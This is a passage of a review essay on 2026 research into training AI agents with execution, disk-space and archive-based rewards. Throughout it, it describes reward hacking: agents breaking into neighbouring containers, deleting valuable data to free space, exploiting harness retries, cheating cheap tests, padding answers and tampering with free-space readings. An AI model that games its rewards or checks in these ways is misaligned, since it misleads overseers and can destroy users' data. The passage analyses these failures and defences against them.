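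Katalin's decline is hard to interpret. The preprint describes its rule for choosing training data in three ways: the datasets with the highest share of working code, the datasets with the most space freed, and the three individual runs that freed the most space. The datasets it lists fit the first description up to v9 and neither of the first two after that. Dodgson and colleagues see the low scores of v12 and v13 as continued degradation, but both versions were trained from the original model on datasets 8, 10 and 11. The second low score therefore looks like a repeat of the first, and shows that this mixture of data reliably gives a poor model. Dataset 11, which was new to the mixture, came from the version that freed the largest share of space while collecting data, so a version that frees a lot of space doesn't necessarily produce good training data for the next one.

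### How much of the gain came from selection

Training on its own output can help a model even without selection, for instance by making its format more consistent. Corrêa and colleagues measured this in a similar loop, where a 4-billion-parameter model solved planning puzzles and a program checked the solutions. On one puzzle, rearranging stacks of blocks, the untrained model solved 52 of 1,000 tasks on average. It solved 154 after five rounds of training on correct solutions, and 79 after five rounds on all its output, correct or not. About a quarter of the gain was therefore possible without selection. The filtered training also used far fewer examples, 356 in the last round compared with 4,017.

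The storage experiment has no such comparison. Training another lineage on unfiltered runs would have shown how much the storage signal contributed. Part of the improvement seems to come from more scripts running at all. In Terese's tests, the share of code that ran rose from 26% at v1 to 80% at v3, while the space freed rose from 3.1% to 12.9%. Code that doesn't run usually frees nothing, so any training that made scripts more reliable would probably have raised the storage score too.

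Two other tests measured skills beyond the training environment. One was HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. All three trained models scored slightly lower on it than the original model, so their progress on storage did not carry over to general programming. The original solved 77.6% of the problems on the first try, compared with 75.6% for Terese v13, 74.1% for Miri v13 and 74.2% for Katalin v13. With four tries, the original solved 85.4%, and the trained models solved 81.7%, 82.3% and 79.9%, respectively.

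On Windows containers, the untrained model freed 3.6% of the space, compared with 15.7% for Terese v13, 8.2% for Miri v13 and 4.8% for Katalin v13. The skill of freeing space seems to transfer to another operating system, at least for Terese and Miri, though these are single figures without intervals.

### Failing on the first try

Most surprisingly, Terese and Katalin stopped writing code that worked on the first try, even though more of the code ran overall. While Terese was collecting training data, its first-try success rate rose from 11% at v1 to 55% at v3, then fell to zero at v6 and stayed there through v13. The share of its code that ran overall rose from 21% at v1 to 85% at v13. Katalin's first-try success rate also fell to zero at v6 and stayed there, while Miri's fluctuated between 0% and 25%.

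Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the agents deliberately wrote code that would fail in informative ways. The harness does not penalize errors, and an agent can learn about the system from an error message and use that information on its next turn. The researchers call this meta-learning and stress that nobody instructed the agents to do it.

A general loss of coding skill is an unlikely explanation, since Terese v13 still solved three-quarters of the HumanEval problems on its first try. But at least three other explanations fit the same numbers:

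- **Extra turns.** The harness gives another attempt after an error. A script that runs cleanly but frees little space gets no second chance at that step. An agent could profit from failing even if the error message contained nothing useful, and a script that deletes files before it crashes has already freed some space. This would be exploitation of the harness, though a fairly harmless kind.
- **Imitation.** Successful runs go into the training data whole, including failed first drafts. If many successful runs begin with an error, fine-tuning teaches the model to begin with an error, whether or not it helped.
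- **A fault in the harness or the records.** A round of 4,500 examples contains at least 500 runs, because one run can produce at most nine examples. It would be odd for a model that samples its text at random never to write working code at the first attempt. A formatting habit that the harness always rejects, or a mistake in the counting, could produce an exact zero.

The separate tests add to the doubt. Terese v9 and v11 never succeeded on the first try during data collection, but did so 31% and 35% of the time in the tests, with intervals well above zero. Data collection and the tests used the same program to generate containers, so a habit in the model's weights should appear in both.

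If failing first were a good strategy, versions that did it should also tend to free more space. Terese's test results show no clear pattern of that kind:

| Terese version | Code that ran | First-try success | Space freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 26% | 18% | 3.1% |
| v3 | 80% | 51% | 12.9% |
| v6 | 73% | 0% | 13.6% |
| v9 | 89% | 31% | 12.8% |
| v11 | 87% | 35% | 13.7% |
| v13 | 88% | 0% | 16.6% |

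Versions 6 and 11 freed almost the same amount of space, although one never succeeded on the first try and the other did so 35% of the time. Katalin's first-try success rate was zero both when it performed best and after it collapsed.

Changing the harness would distinguish between the explanations. If the agents fail first to get information, replacing each error message with the word "error" should make failing less useful. If they fail to get extra turns, giving them as many turns after working code as after failed code should remove the reason to fail. If they are imitating their own drafts, leaving failed scripts out of the training data should restore first-try success without reducing free disk space. Dodgson and colleagues report none of these tests, so calling the failures "deliberate" goes beyond their evidence.

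### Whether free space can be gamed

The argument that proxy optimization is impossible starts from the premise that the agent needs storage to persist, because storage can hold copies of the agent and its training data. On this view, a trick that raises the score without helping the agent persist would use up the storage it depends on, and would therefore die out.

In the experiment, however, no version depended on the space it freed. The team's own training process produced the next version from a filtered file of examples, whatever had happened in the containers. Katalin lost most of its ability to free space at v12, and the process still produced a v13. If the agents made a container network unusable, the team's program generated a new one and the process continued, whereas GitLab's engineers could not replace their company's systems with a fresh copy. Space freed before the breakdown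 still counted as a success under the selection rule.

The formal rule does not check whether a run has wrecked the system, which should matter a great deal to a method based on survival. The abstract says that the environment propagates only behavior that preserves the possibility of future interaction, but the rule checks only whether ΔR is positive at the end of a run. Dodgson and colleagues acknowledge in their formal analysis that, at the moment of selection, a strategy that works only in the present state of the system looks the same as one that will continue to work. Deleting a cache that refills every week and deleting a program that the system needs tomorrow can both pass.

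Free disk space also doesn't measure the value of what the agent deleted. A 12 GB package cache and a 12 GB archive of family photos both give ΔR = +12 GB. The prompt asks for space for future backups, so an agent could make room by deleting the data somebody meant to back up. It would not have to tamper with the measurement, because the space really would be free. Similarly, the agent in Byrnes's example really does get its user to exercise, but by force.

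In the preprint, Dodgson and colleagues map the strategies the agents described but don't report what the agents deleted. The strategies became fewer and more alike over time, which they call "negative-space learning", or learning by discarding what fails. Readers can't tell from a strategy's description, even a routine-sounding one like their example "clear cache", which files the script removed. The analysis of new strategies is also hard to check, because the text still has a placeholder where the name of the clustering method should be.

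In Alhajir and colleagues' proposal, any action that gains disk space is correct, including deleting data on other machines. They accept every reward hack except editing the metric, and count it as a success if an agent buys its followers or hacks its owner's other trading accounts. This makes the proxy reward and the gold reward identical by definition, so the only hacking left is tampering with the metric. Someone who wants only a larger number can accept that. But the team did not want to sell the storage version, which it calls "a predatory operating system", too ungovernable to be a practical product.

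In principle, an agent can still tamper with this signal. If it can run code in a container, it might alter the tools that report free space there, unless the harness measures free space from outside. A less obvious trick is to create a large file and delete it later. If the agent does both in one run and the harness takes its first reading in between, the run shows a gain. If the agent creates the file in one run and deletes it in a later one, the first run fails the filter but the later one passes. Dodgson and colleagues don't report any such tampering or say that they looked for it, although other researchers have measured how often agents tamper with their scorers.

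The claim that the agents learned without an objective or explicit instruction also needs qualifying, because the system prompt contains the goal and other prompts contain instructions to explore, list strategies and carry one out. The storage filter selected among attempts at a task that people had already described in the prompts. Testing an agent with no stated goal would have better shown whether selection alone can produce this behavior.

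### What selection does to restraint

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of this situation. Many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Copies that take the rewarded action produce m copies each, and the others produce none. If the sandbox always rewards the task and a share f of the copies chooses it, the population grows by a factor of m × f per generation.

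A population with f = 0.99 therefore grows 1.1 times as fast per generation as one with f = 0.90. After 50 generations, it is about 117 times as large if both started at the same size. Selection acts only on what agents do, so it favors those that always choose the task, whatever objectives their developers gave them. If a population that always chooses the task later enters an environment that sometimes rewards conduct, it dies out the first time conduct is rewarded.

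The storage filter resembles the sandbox. An agent that leaves a database alone frees no space, so its run is kept out of the training data, while a run that deletes the database is included. The experiment has no equivalent of the later environment, in which somebody needs the database. The analogy is loose, since Brennan and colleagues model whole agents that reproduce or vanish, while Dodgson and colleagues copy examples of text into a training set. Real survival pressure would fix only part of the problem. If the agent's own files were on the containers, it would have a reason to protect them and whatever they needed to run, but not the photos.

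Developers usually train commercial language models to refuse destructive requests. Dodgson and colleagues made the agents break out into neighboring containers partly to see how long an open commercial model would take to unlearn those refusals. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the same effect can occur in deployed models when developers retrain them on the outputs that users chose to keep, because the users' choices act as an implicit reward that can work against safety training. The storage experiment could have measured how quickly a model unlearns its refusals, but the results don't include a count of refusals for any version.

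## Program execution as a check on a learned scorer

Dodgson and colleagues could check free disk space after every run because reading it takes only a moment. Other outcomes are far slower and more expensive to measure. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose better ways of training other models. To test one proposal, they had to train a model from scratch, which could take 45 hours on a high-end chip. A typical reinforcement learning run would score 25,600 proposals, which would cost more than $16 million.

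To run fewer real tests, developers can train a scorer to predict the outcome and use its predictions as the reward. They then run the real test on only a sample and use the results to correct the scorer. Settlement means checking an earlier claim or prediction against what happened. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for it. It is a small preprint by two industry researchers, who ran the reinforcement learning experiment on a single consumer computer. However, they wrote down most of their predictions in advance and report the ones that failed.

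### Predict now, check later

Reddy M and Karmakar propose the following loop:

1. The model works on a task and makes claims with probabilities, such as "this function passes its tests, 90%".
2. A learned scorer immediately estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The model's reward depends on both probabilities.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the model with that reward.
4. Claims that execution or later observation can check go into a queue.
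5. When a result arrives, the system retrains the scorer on it. The scorer learns from nothing else.
6. The system tracks the scorer's average absolute error on checked claims, which they call drift. If drift gets too high, the scorer's reward counts for less and the system checks more claims.

The reward in step 2 uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest probability. But until results arrive, the reward uses the scorer's estimate in place of the outcome, so the model learns to agree with the scorer. If the scorer gives the function a 60% chance of passing, the model does best by claiming 60% too, whatever the true chance is.

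Nobody has built the whole loop. The experiments test its core, in which a search program or a language model writes code, a simple statistical model scores it, and test results correct the scorer.

### How much a flawed scorer wastes

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N selection, which means drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest rating. Let P be a candidate's rating and G its gold reward, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then

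G = rP + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is normal noise, independent of P. Selection looks only at P, so the winner's Z still averages 0. This gives

E[G of the winner] = r × E[highest of N ratings].

The highest of 16 candidates' ratings averages 1.766, whether the scorer is perfect or has r = 0.5. The chosen candidate's gold reward averages 1.766 with the perfect scorer but only 0.883 with the other, so the rating alone doesn't show the loss.

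To reach 1.766 in gold reward, the flawed scorer needs enough candidates for the highest rating to average 3.532. For very large N, the expected maximum is close to √(2 ln N), which leads to a simple formula for the number of candidates:

N′ = N^(1/r²) = 16⁴ = 65,536.

However, the approximation is poor for small N. For 16 candidates, it gives 2.35, when the true value is 1.77. Using the exact expected maximum, the flawed scorer needs about 2,860 candidates, which is 179 times as many as the perfect scorer needs but 23 times fewer than the formula gives. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the formula would be accurate at practical sizes, but in their simulations it overstated the number of candidates needed by up to 24 times. They report this as a failed prediction, yet in their conclusion they still present the formula as exact.

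Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already derived an equivalent result for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. In this model, more selection always raises the gold reward, though more slowly than with a perfect scorer. They also saw that this was the result's main weakness, because the gold reward in their experiments rose and then fell.

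### When more selection makes things worse

This fall is known as overoptimization. To measure it, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller models on its labels to act as proxies. For best-of-N selection, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the original model would produce (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are fitted constants. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, after which further selection does harm. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

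Reddy M and Karmakar looked for the same pattern in a setting where execution supplies the gold reward. Each task has a hidden program of four steps, chosen from six operations such as "add one", "double" and "square". A candidate's gold reward is the share of eight inputs for which it gives the same output as the hidden program. The learned scorer is a linear regression fitted to 1,000 random programs per task. It scores a program without running it, using only which operations the program contains and which ones are next to each other.

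Over 60 tasks, a single random program had an average gold reward of 0.079. With 2,048 candidates, selection by execution raised the average to 0.831, while selection by the learned scorer raised it to only 0.104. The scorer's picks were best at around 512 candidates. With more candidates, their gold reward fell while the scorer's ratings of them kept rising.

In a larger replication, with ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs, the collapse did not recur. The gold reward of the programs picked by a similar simple scorer leveled off, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a stronger scorer, built from decision trees, the gold reward was still rising at N = 4,096, where it reached 0.357. The simple scorer achieved 32% of the gold reward that execution achieved, and the stronger one 59%. Of the ten predictions registered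 for this replication, five held, one held in part and three failed. The tenth relied on an invalid test, which compared the final value with the highest of 13 noisy values and so would show a "decline" in almost any data.

Whether a flawed scorer leads to a plateau or a collapse depends on the kind of error it makes. As in the rubric experiments, the gold reward falls only if the errors favor some kind of bad candidate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that in best-of-N selection, overrating every candidate equally doesn't change which one wins. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every attempt. Noise only diluted the training signal, but the model that hacked its verifier padded its answers, and the padding didn't show in the aggregate score.

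### Language models as judges of code

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models as scorers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 to 48 programs for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems with tests. Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated the programs without running them, and the test results served as the gold reward.

The main measure was soundness, the average gold reward of the judge's pick divided by that of the best candidate available. For Haiku, soundness fell from 0.835 with two candidates to 0.729 with 32 on MBPP, and from 0.889 to 0.750 on HumanEval. Sonnet's fell from 0.855 to 0.821 on MBPP, a drop that could be due to chance. A better judge helped considerably, which contradicts the strong claim that every judge fails as the number of candidates grows.

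The soundness ratio can fall even while the judge's picks improve, because the best of 32 programs is usually better than the best of two. A random pick would also score far above zero, because most of the programs worked. On 40 of the MBPP problems, the average candidate had a gold reward of 0.81. Half of the MBPP problems and 89% of the HumanEval problems dropped out of the analysis because all their candidates scored the same, leaving only 18 HumanEval problems.

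These results also contradicted the normal model. Haiku's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but a soundness of 0.74. In the larger program-synthesis test, the simple scorer deviated from the model in the opposite direction, with a correlation of about 0.50 and a soundness of 0.32.

To repair the model, Reddy M and Karmakar estimate the correlation from ranks instead of ratings, since only the order of the ratings affects which candidate wins. A judge that rates almost everything 0.9 or 1.0 can have a low ordinary correlation with the test results and still put the programs in a useful order. They then simulate selection using the actual spread of test scores. For 21 problems with Haiku as the judge, the median error in predicted soundness was 0.041, compared with 0.793 using the ordinary correlation. Part of this improvement probably comes from using the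 actual test scores, because they reflect the average program's high score, which the normal model sets to zero. Getting those scores requires running the programs, so the method is better at explaining a judge's performance than at forecasting it. In the program-synthesis test, the repaired model was still off by 0.137.

They also conclude that selection threatens judges more than persuasion does. Among 32 honest programs per problem, the one that Haiku overrated most had a rating 0.53 above its test score. When a model was told to write subtly wrong code, Haiku's ratings were 0.21 below the test scores. But this compares the worst of 32 cases with a typical one. The supposedly wrong code also mostly worked, with a test score of 0.839, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that is good at deceiving judges.

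### Correcting the scorer with real results

Running programs provides information that the scorer doesn't have. In the small program-synthesis test, each round ran the 32 top-rated programs out of 512 and retrained the scorer on the results. After ten rounds, the gold reward of the top pick had risen from 0.154 to 0.306. Without retraining, it fell to 0.125. Retraining also led to higher gold rewards in the larger replication, with 0.312 against 0.180 when using the simple scorer and 0.358 against 0.272 when using the stronger one.

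Retraining also limited overrating when search programs looked for overrated candidates, including one that moved to unchecked regions after every retraining. Ratings exceeded the gold reward by 0.26 to 0.28 with a frozen scorer and by at most about 0.04 with a retrained one. In one of the three searches, though, retraining did not lead to better programs. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a fault in that search, which kept comparing new candidates with an outdated rating.

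In the replication, 300 execution results from top-rated programs improved the scorer more than 3,000 from random programs. Selecting programs by score favors those the scorer overrates, so those errors are the most important to correct.

Lin and colleagues found the same in a far more realistic setting. Their scorer, GPT-6 Sol, predicted the gain from each proposal using the records of 100 real experiments. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, learned to write proposals that Sol rated highly. At three points during training, the researchers carried out some of the top-rated proposals (about 100 in total) and added the results to Sol's records.

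When the records stayed fixed, Sol's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than chance. With updated records, it stayed between 61% and 69%. In one example of how this happened, Sol predicted a clear gain from a change to an optimizer, but a real run showed a loss. In the run with fixed records, the share of proposals for the affected model family that included this change grew from 30% to 79%. In the run with updated records, the first update included the real result, and the share fell to 8%.

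When the researchers checked the top-rated proposals during training, the trained model's proposals on new tasks lowered the test loss by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte. The gain was 10.8 when they checked random proposals, and 14.8 when they instead gave Sol 100 extra random records at the start.

Checking top-rated programs no longer worked better than checking random ones when Reddy M and Karmakar moved to real Python code and a single scorer for all problems. With 720 checks each, checking top-rated programs gave a soundness score of 0.147, compared with 0.170 for random programs. They tested and rejected two explanations: that the scorer was too weak to choose useful checks, and that the checks covered too narrow a range of programs. A third explanation, still untested, is that correcting the scorer's errors on top-rated programs made it worse at ranking other programs.

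How the scorer is given the results also matters. When Reddy M and Karmakar showed Haiku a list of its own past errors, its average error on the programs it selected rose from 0.352 to 0.397. A small statistical model, trained on Haiku's ratings and features of the code, reduced the error to 0.146. Lin and colleagues succeeded by adding results to the prompt, but they used a much stronger model and gave it records of experiments instead of a list of mistakes.

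Rescaling the ratings to match test results on average reduced Haiku's error on new problems by 29.9%, but it cannot change which program ranks first. Because Haiku underrated most programs, the correction generally raised ratings, including those that were already too high. For the most overrated programs, the gap between rating and test score grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

None of these corrections led Haiku to choose better programs on MBPP, but its top pick was already perfect on 34 of 40 problems, which left little room for improvement.

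Adding more ordinary labels improves results slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied scorers trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. They proved, for a simplified model, that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √(log M), provided that selection is strong enough to use the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only about 40%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, fit this curve well. The proof assumes that the comparisons are chosen without any knowledge of the answers' quality. Checking top-rated candidates by execution breaks that assumption, which may be why a few hundred checks can help so much.

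### Four rewards for the same model

In the most direct test of settlement, Reddy M and Karmakar used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on MBPP for 400 steps with four different rewards. Three of the runs used a simple scorer built from 1,600 executed programs. The scorer stayed frozen in the first run. In the other two, it was retrained every 25 steps on 10% of the model's recent programs, labeled by a language model judge in one run and by running the tests in the other. The fourth run had no scorer and used the test results of every program as the reward.

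| Reward | Average reward at the end | Executed reward at the end | Highest executed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Scorer retrained on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Scorer retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The executed reward is what the programs earned when the tests ran. With the frozen scorer, the model eventually wrote fragments of about 17 tokens that the scorer rated highly but that almost never worked. Retraining the scorer on test results made the executed reward about six times as high. It also beat retraining on the judge's labels by 0.109, although the two runs used the same scorer, schedule and number of labels. The judge's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average, so retraining on them used one proxy to correct another.

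Each reward was tested in only one run, and all four runs ended well below their peaks. In the run rewarded by test results, the reward and the executed reward are identical, so a scorer's errors cannot explain the fall from 0.687 to 0.460. Part of that fall may be due to luck in the peak itself, since the highest of many noisy averages is partly luck. The same problem invalidated one of the registered tests in the replication. Another run's fall from 0.617 to 0.063 is much too large to be explained this way.

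It is also unclear whether settlement taught the model to write better programs. The first scorer was a regression fitted to the untrained model's programs, so its average rating at the start of training, 0.442, should have been close to the programs' actual average. If it was, the run with full testing ended about where it began, and the run with settlement ended slightly lower. Settlement would then have prevented most of the damage from a bad scorer without making the model much better at programming.

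Step 6 of the loop uses drift to detect when the model has begun to exploit the scorer, but this alarm failed. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between drift and the amount by which ratings exceeded executed reward. Over 15 retrainings the correlation was 0.06, and a second version of the comparison gave −0.40.

They offer no explanation, but the definition of drift suggests one. Suppose the scorer rates ten programs at 0.5 each. If five pass and five fail, the ratings are right on average, and the mean absolute error is 0.5. If all ten fail, the ratings are far too high, but the mean absolute error is still 0.5. An alarm based on the signed error, rating minus result, would distinguish the two cases.

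### Spending a limited number of checks

A developer can also use the sampled checks to correct individual rewards without retraining a scorer. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with programming problems that had two tests, an exploitable one that took few resources to run and a reliable one that took many. A program earned a reward of 3.5 for passing the exploitable test and 0.5 for failing it.

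Suppose the model writes 16 programs for a problem. Four pass the quick test by cheating and get a reward of 3.5, while the other twelve fail and get 0.5. The average reward is 1.25, so before scaling, GRPO gives each cheat a weight of +2.25 and each failure −0.75. If the slower test catches all four cheats and lowers their reward to 0.5, all 16 programs have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues instead lower the cheats' reward to −2.5. The average becomes −0.25, which gives each cheat a weight of −2.25 and each failure +0.75, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the slower test.

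They also check groups with few passing programs first. A cheating program gets a weight of +2.81 if it is the only one of 16 to pass, but +0.75 if twelve pass, so catching it in the first case changes the training more.

At the start, about a quarter of the programs were cheats. When the researchers checked the groups with the fewest passes first, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked random programs with the same penalty and budget rule, 46% to 56% of programs were cheats by the end, despite about twice as many checks. On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, checking the groups with the fewest passes came within about two percentage points of checking everything, with 28% of the checks.

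### Whether reality can be gamed

Li and colleagues assume that the resource-intensive test is reliable. Reddy M and Karmakar go further and write that reality is the only reward function that "cannot be gamed, only predicted", although their experiments use a short list of tests to represent reality.

A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2020, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900. The program-synthesis experiments could not detect this kind of error, because selection by execution and the gold reward used the same eight or 16 inputs, which gave execution a soundness of 1 by definition. Comparing the selected programs with the hidden program on other inputs would have shown how many had matched the tests by coincidence.

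Tests for larger tasks leave more unchecked. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), test-based rewards for coding agents depend only on the final state of the code, not on how the agent got there. An agent may also attack the test code.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that training against a fixed verifier cannot reveal when the verifier has accepted an incorrect program. An accepted program earns the same reward whether it is correct or fails on an input that nobody tested, so the training records are identical in both cases. Distinguishing the two requires information from outside the training process, such as additional tests or an expert's review of some accepted programs.

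The same reasoning explains why settlement worked in the experiments. Execution supplied information that the learned scorer lacked, so it could correct the scorer, though not the tests.

Settlement also leaves out claims that nobody can check. A claim that a function passes its tests enters the queue in step 4, but a claim that the function will be easy to maintain does not, unless somebody defines a measurement for it and waits for the result. If the scorer overrates claims that are never checked, settlement won't correct it, and the model can earn more by making more of them. Reddy M and Karmakar mention a related risk, that a model might stake only claims that are easy to settle.

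An agent can also game its predictions when it can influence the result. For example, an agent that predicts tonight's backup will fail can break the backup. Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge this as an open safety problem and list attacks on the test environment and deliberate delays in settlement as further risks. They suggest rewarding only predictions about outcomes that the agent does not manipulate. This condition is hard for a coding agent to meet because most of the outcomes it could predict are results of its own work.

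## Scientific datasets and archives as the source of reward

An agent can't influence a measurement recorded years ago, whereas an agent that predicts a backup will fail can break the backup to make its prediction come true. Because the results in a scientific archive already exist, a developer can also score a claim about flu without waiting for the next flu season. But nobody can go back and take measurements that the archive lacks, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

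### Turning a dataset into a task

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. The developer splits a dataset, for instance showing 8,000 patient records and hiding 2,000.
2. The agent receives the visible part, a question and a place to run code.
3. It analyzes the data and submits a claim, or a program that makes predictions.
4. The evaluator compares the submission with the hidden part and turns the result into a score.

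Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, follow this recipe closely to test agents that build prediction models from tables. The agent sees training rows with their answers and validation rows without them. It has to submit a working program, which the evaluator reruns on raw data in a fresh process and scores once on hidden test rows. The score is

q = (agent's result − baseline) / (reference model's result − baseline)

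If a trivial baseline is right 70% of the time, the reference model 90% and the agent's program 85%, then q = 0.75.

Many scientific claims are about a whole dataset rather than a single row. One example is the claim that flu cases in one age group help to predict next week's total, and whether it holds depends on the method of analysis. For such claims, a developer can hide an analysis instead of data.

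### SciDisco's hidden graph of evidence

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this second approach in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*. Their system, SciDisco, gives the agent the whole dataset but hides a reference analysis of it. They built 1,686 environments from public sources, including 1,153 from UCI and OpenML, two general collections of machine-learning datasets. The rest came from more specialized sources, including US economic statistics, the protein database UniProt, river measurements and flu reports.

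For each dataset, a language model fills in hypothesis templates for that type of data. A program then runs the reference analysis and drops the task if the analysis fails or produces nothing that can be checked. The evaluator stores the accepted analysis as a graph in which each node is a step and each arrow links a step to one that depends on it.

One task uses 1,379 rows of weekly flu reports. Its graph begins with four steps in a fixed order: load the data, summarize them, line up each week with the week before, and fit a model. Six checks of the model follow, such as whether its errors have constant variance and whether another method leads to the same conclusion. The graph ends with the submission.

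The agent never sees this graph. A turn earns credit only if its output contains new evidence for exactly one step whose prerequisites are complete, and if the code performs the right kind of analysis. Repeating a step, jumping ahead or combining several steps in one script earns nothing. With N steps plus the submission, each accepted turn earns

r = 1 / (N + 1)

or about 0.091 in the flu task. For steps that support a claim, the verifier works out the quantities from what the code produced, so the agent can't earn credit by printing a plausible number.

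Training compares eight attempts at the same task, turn by turn. If six of them earn credit on turn four, the average reward for that turn is 0.068. Those six get a weight of +0.023 on that turn and the other two get −0.068. Ordinary GRPO would give every turn in an attempt the same weight, so it would penalize a useful step in a failed attempt.

Simpler step rewards can teach a model to repeat trivial steps, which the rule against repeats prevents. But loading the data receives the same reward as fitting the model, and an experienced analyst who fits and checks a model in one script receives no reward for that turn.

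### How much human judgment the graph contains

Ten experts in the datasets' fields reviewed the types of step, their order, the required diagnostics and the criteria for accepting a step, but not model outputs. Their review therefore supports the plausibility of the rules, but it doesn't show how often the verifier is wrong. Researchers did measure the error rates of rubric judges.

The flu task contains several debatable choices. The total being predicted includes the age group used to predict it, so a strong relationship is unsurprising. In the published example, the model's errors failed the test of constant variance, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶⁶. An analyst might then refit the model. The graph has no step for that, although its last check compares alternative methods. The agent also reported a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵ for the model and later a confidence interval of 5.25 to 5.41 for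 the effect. The verifier accepted both, but an interval that narrow implies a far smaller p-value, so the two figures must rest on different estimates or different standard errors.

In this respect the graph resembles a rubric that a program applies. An agent can't raise its score through persuasive writing, because the program checks what the code did instead of what the agent wrote about it. But the choice of steps still comes from people and templates. A high score means the agent analyzed the data much as the reference did. No data are held back to test whether the claim is true elsewhere, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that accepted progress is "still a proxy for scientific quality".

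They checked more thoroughly for leaks. They searched all 1,686 prompts for reference answers, tolerances, step names and checker code, ran a similar search on the 5,620 worked examples used in training, and found nothing in either. They also compared the training data with the files of three benchmarks, using hashes (fingerprints that change if a file changes at all), and found no match among 720 benchmark files. A copy with one column removed would have a different hash, so they also compared source names and again found no match.

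### What the training achieved

Xu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to imitate the worked examples. They then applied reinforcement learning with credit for each turn. For comparison, they also ran GRPO from the same starting point. On DataSciBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that programs check, the success rates were:

| Training | Success rate |
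|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 32.4% |
| Worked examples | 46.8% |
| Worked examples, then GRPO | 49.5% |
| Worked examples, then credit for each turn | 56.3% |

Imitation accounts for 60% of the total gain. The best evidence that the graph works as a reward is the 6.8-point difference between the last two rows of the table, though the table gives only one figure per method and no error bars.

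On DiscoveryBench, where agents form hypotheses from scientific datasets, training raised the model's score from 20.0 to 35.2, slightly above the best of the larger models in the comparison. A language model judged how well each hypothesis matched the reference, so the result depends on how reliable that judge is. On business data, the trained model improved from 12.4% to only 17.8%, while a specialized model with 8 billion parameters reached 38.9%.

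### Process scores, hidden tests and private references

A score for following good procedure can diverge from the quality of the result, as GRACE-DS shows by measuring both. Its process reward gives a weight of 0.55 to predictive performance, 0.15 to planning and 0.30 to the code. When Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents to maximize this reward, in two versions of the prompt, it rose by only 0.003 and 0.014, while quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050 and 0.039. Within a task, the two scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.30. These agents were only instructed to maximize the reward, and training would optimize for it much more strongly. SciDisco's training has no hidden test that would reveal a decline in quality.

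Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, hide something else again: the output of working scientific software. They took 27 codebases, including programs that simulate oceans and plasmas, and made 2,812 tasks, nearly all of which ask an agent to repair damaged code or rewrite a missing part. A private check compares each computed value c with the reference r and accepts it if

|c − r| ≤ a + ρ|r|

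where a and ρ are the allowed absolute and relative errors. With a = 0.001, ρ = 0.01 and a reference of 2, a value may be off by 0.021. To choose these tolerances, curators first measure how far the outputs move when the inputs change slightly. Some simulations, such as fast-diverging flows, vary too much for this. For those, the check compares overall properties such as conserved quantities.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate on 85 hard tasks, at 67.1%. Geng and colleagues reviewed attempts by Fable and GPT-6 Astra and found that most failures came from not following the reference code's conventions. The reward measures agreement with existing software, so an agent could lose points for correcting a physics error in that software.

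| Environment | What the agent gets | What stays hidden | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE-DS | Training rows, and validation rows without answers | Test rows | The predictions hold for new rows from the same source |
| SciDisco | The whole dataset | A reference analysis | The agent's analysis matches the reference |
| ScienceIDE | Damaged or incomplete code | The intact code's output | The new code reproduces that output |

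### What three biological archives could decide

Of the three designs, only hidden rows test a claim against data the agent has not seen. Such a test is more conclusive when it contains more independent cases. Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026) studied this in *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, using fixed selection rules instead of language-model agents. After measuring thousands of compounds once, a laboratory must choose which ones to measure again. Some archives already contain the follow-up measurements for every compound, so researchers can look up what each choice would have found.

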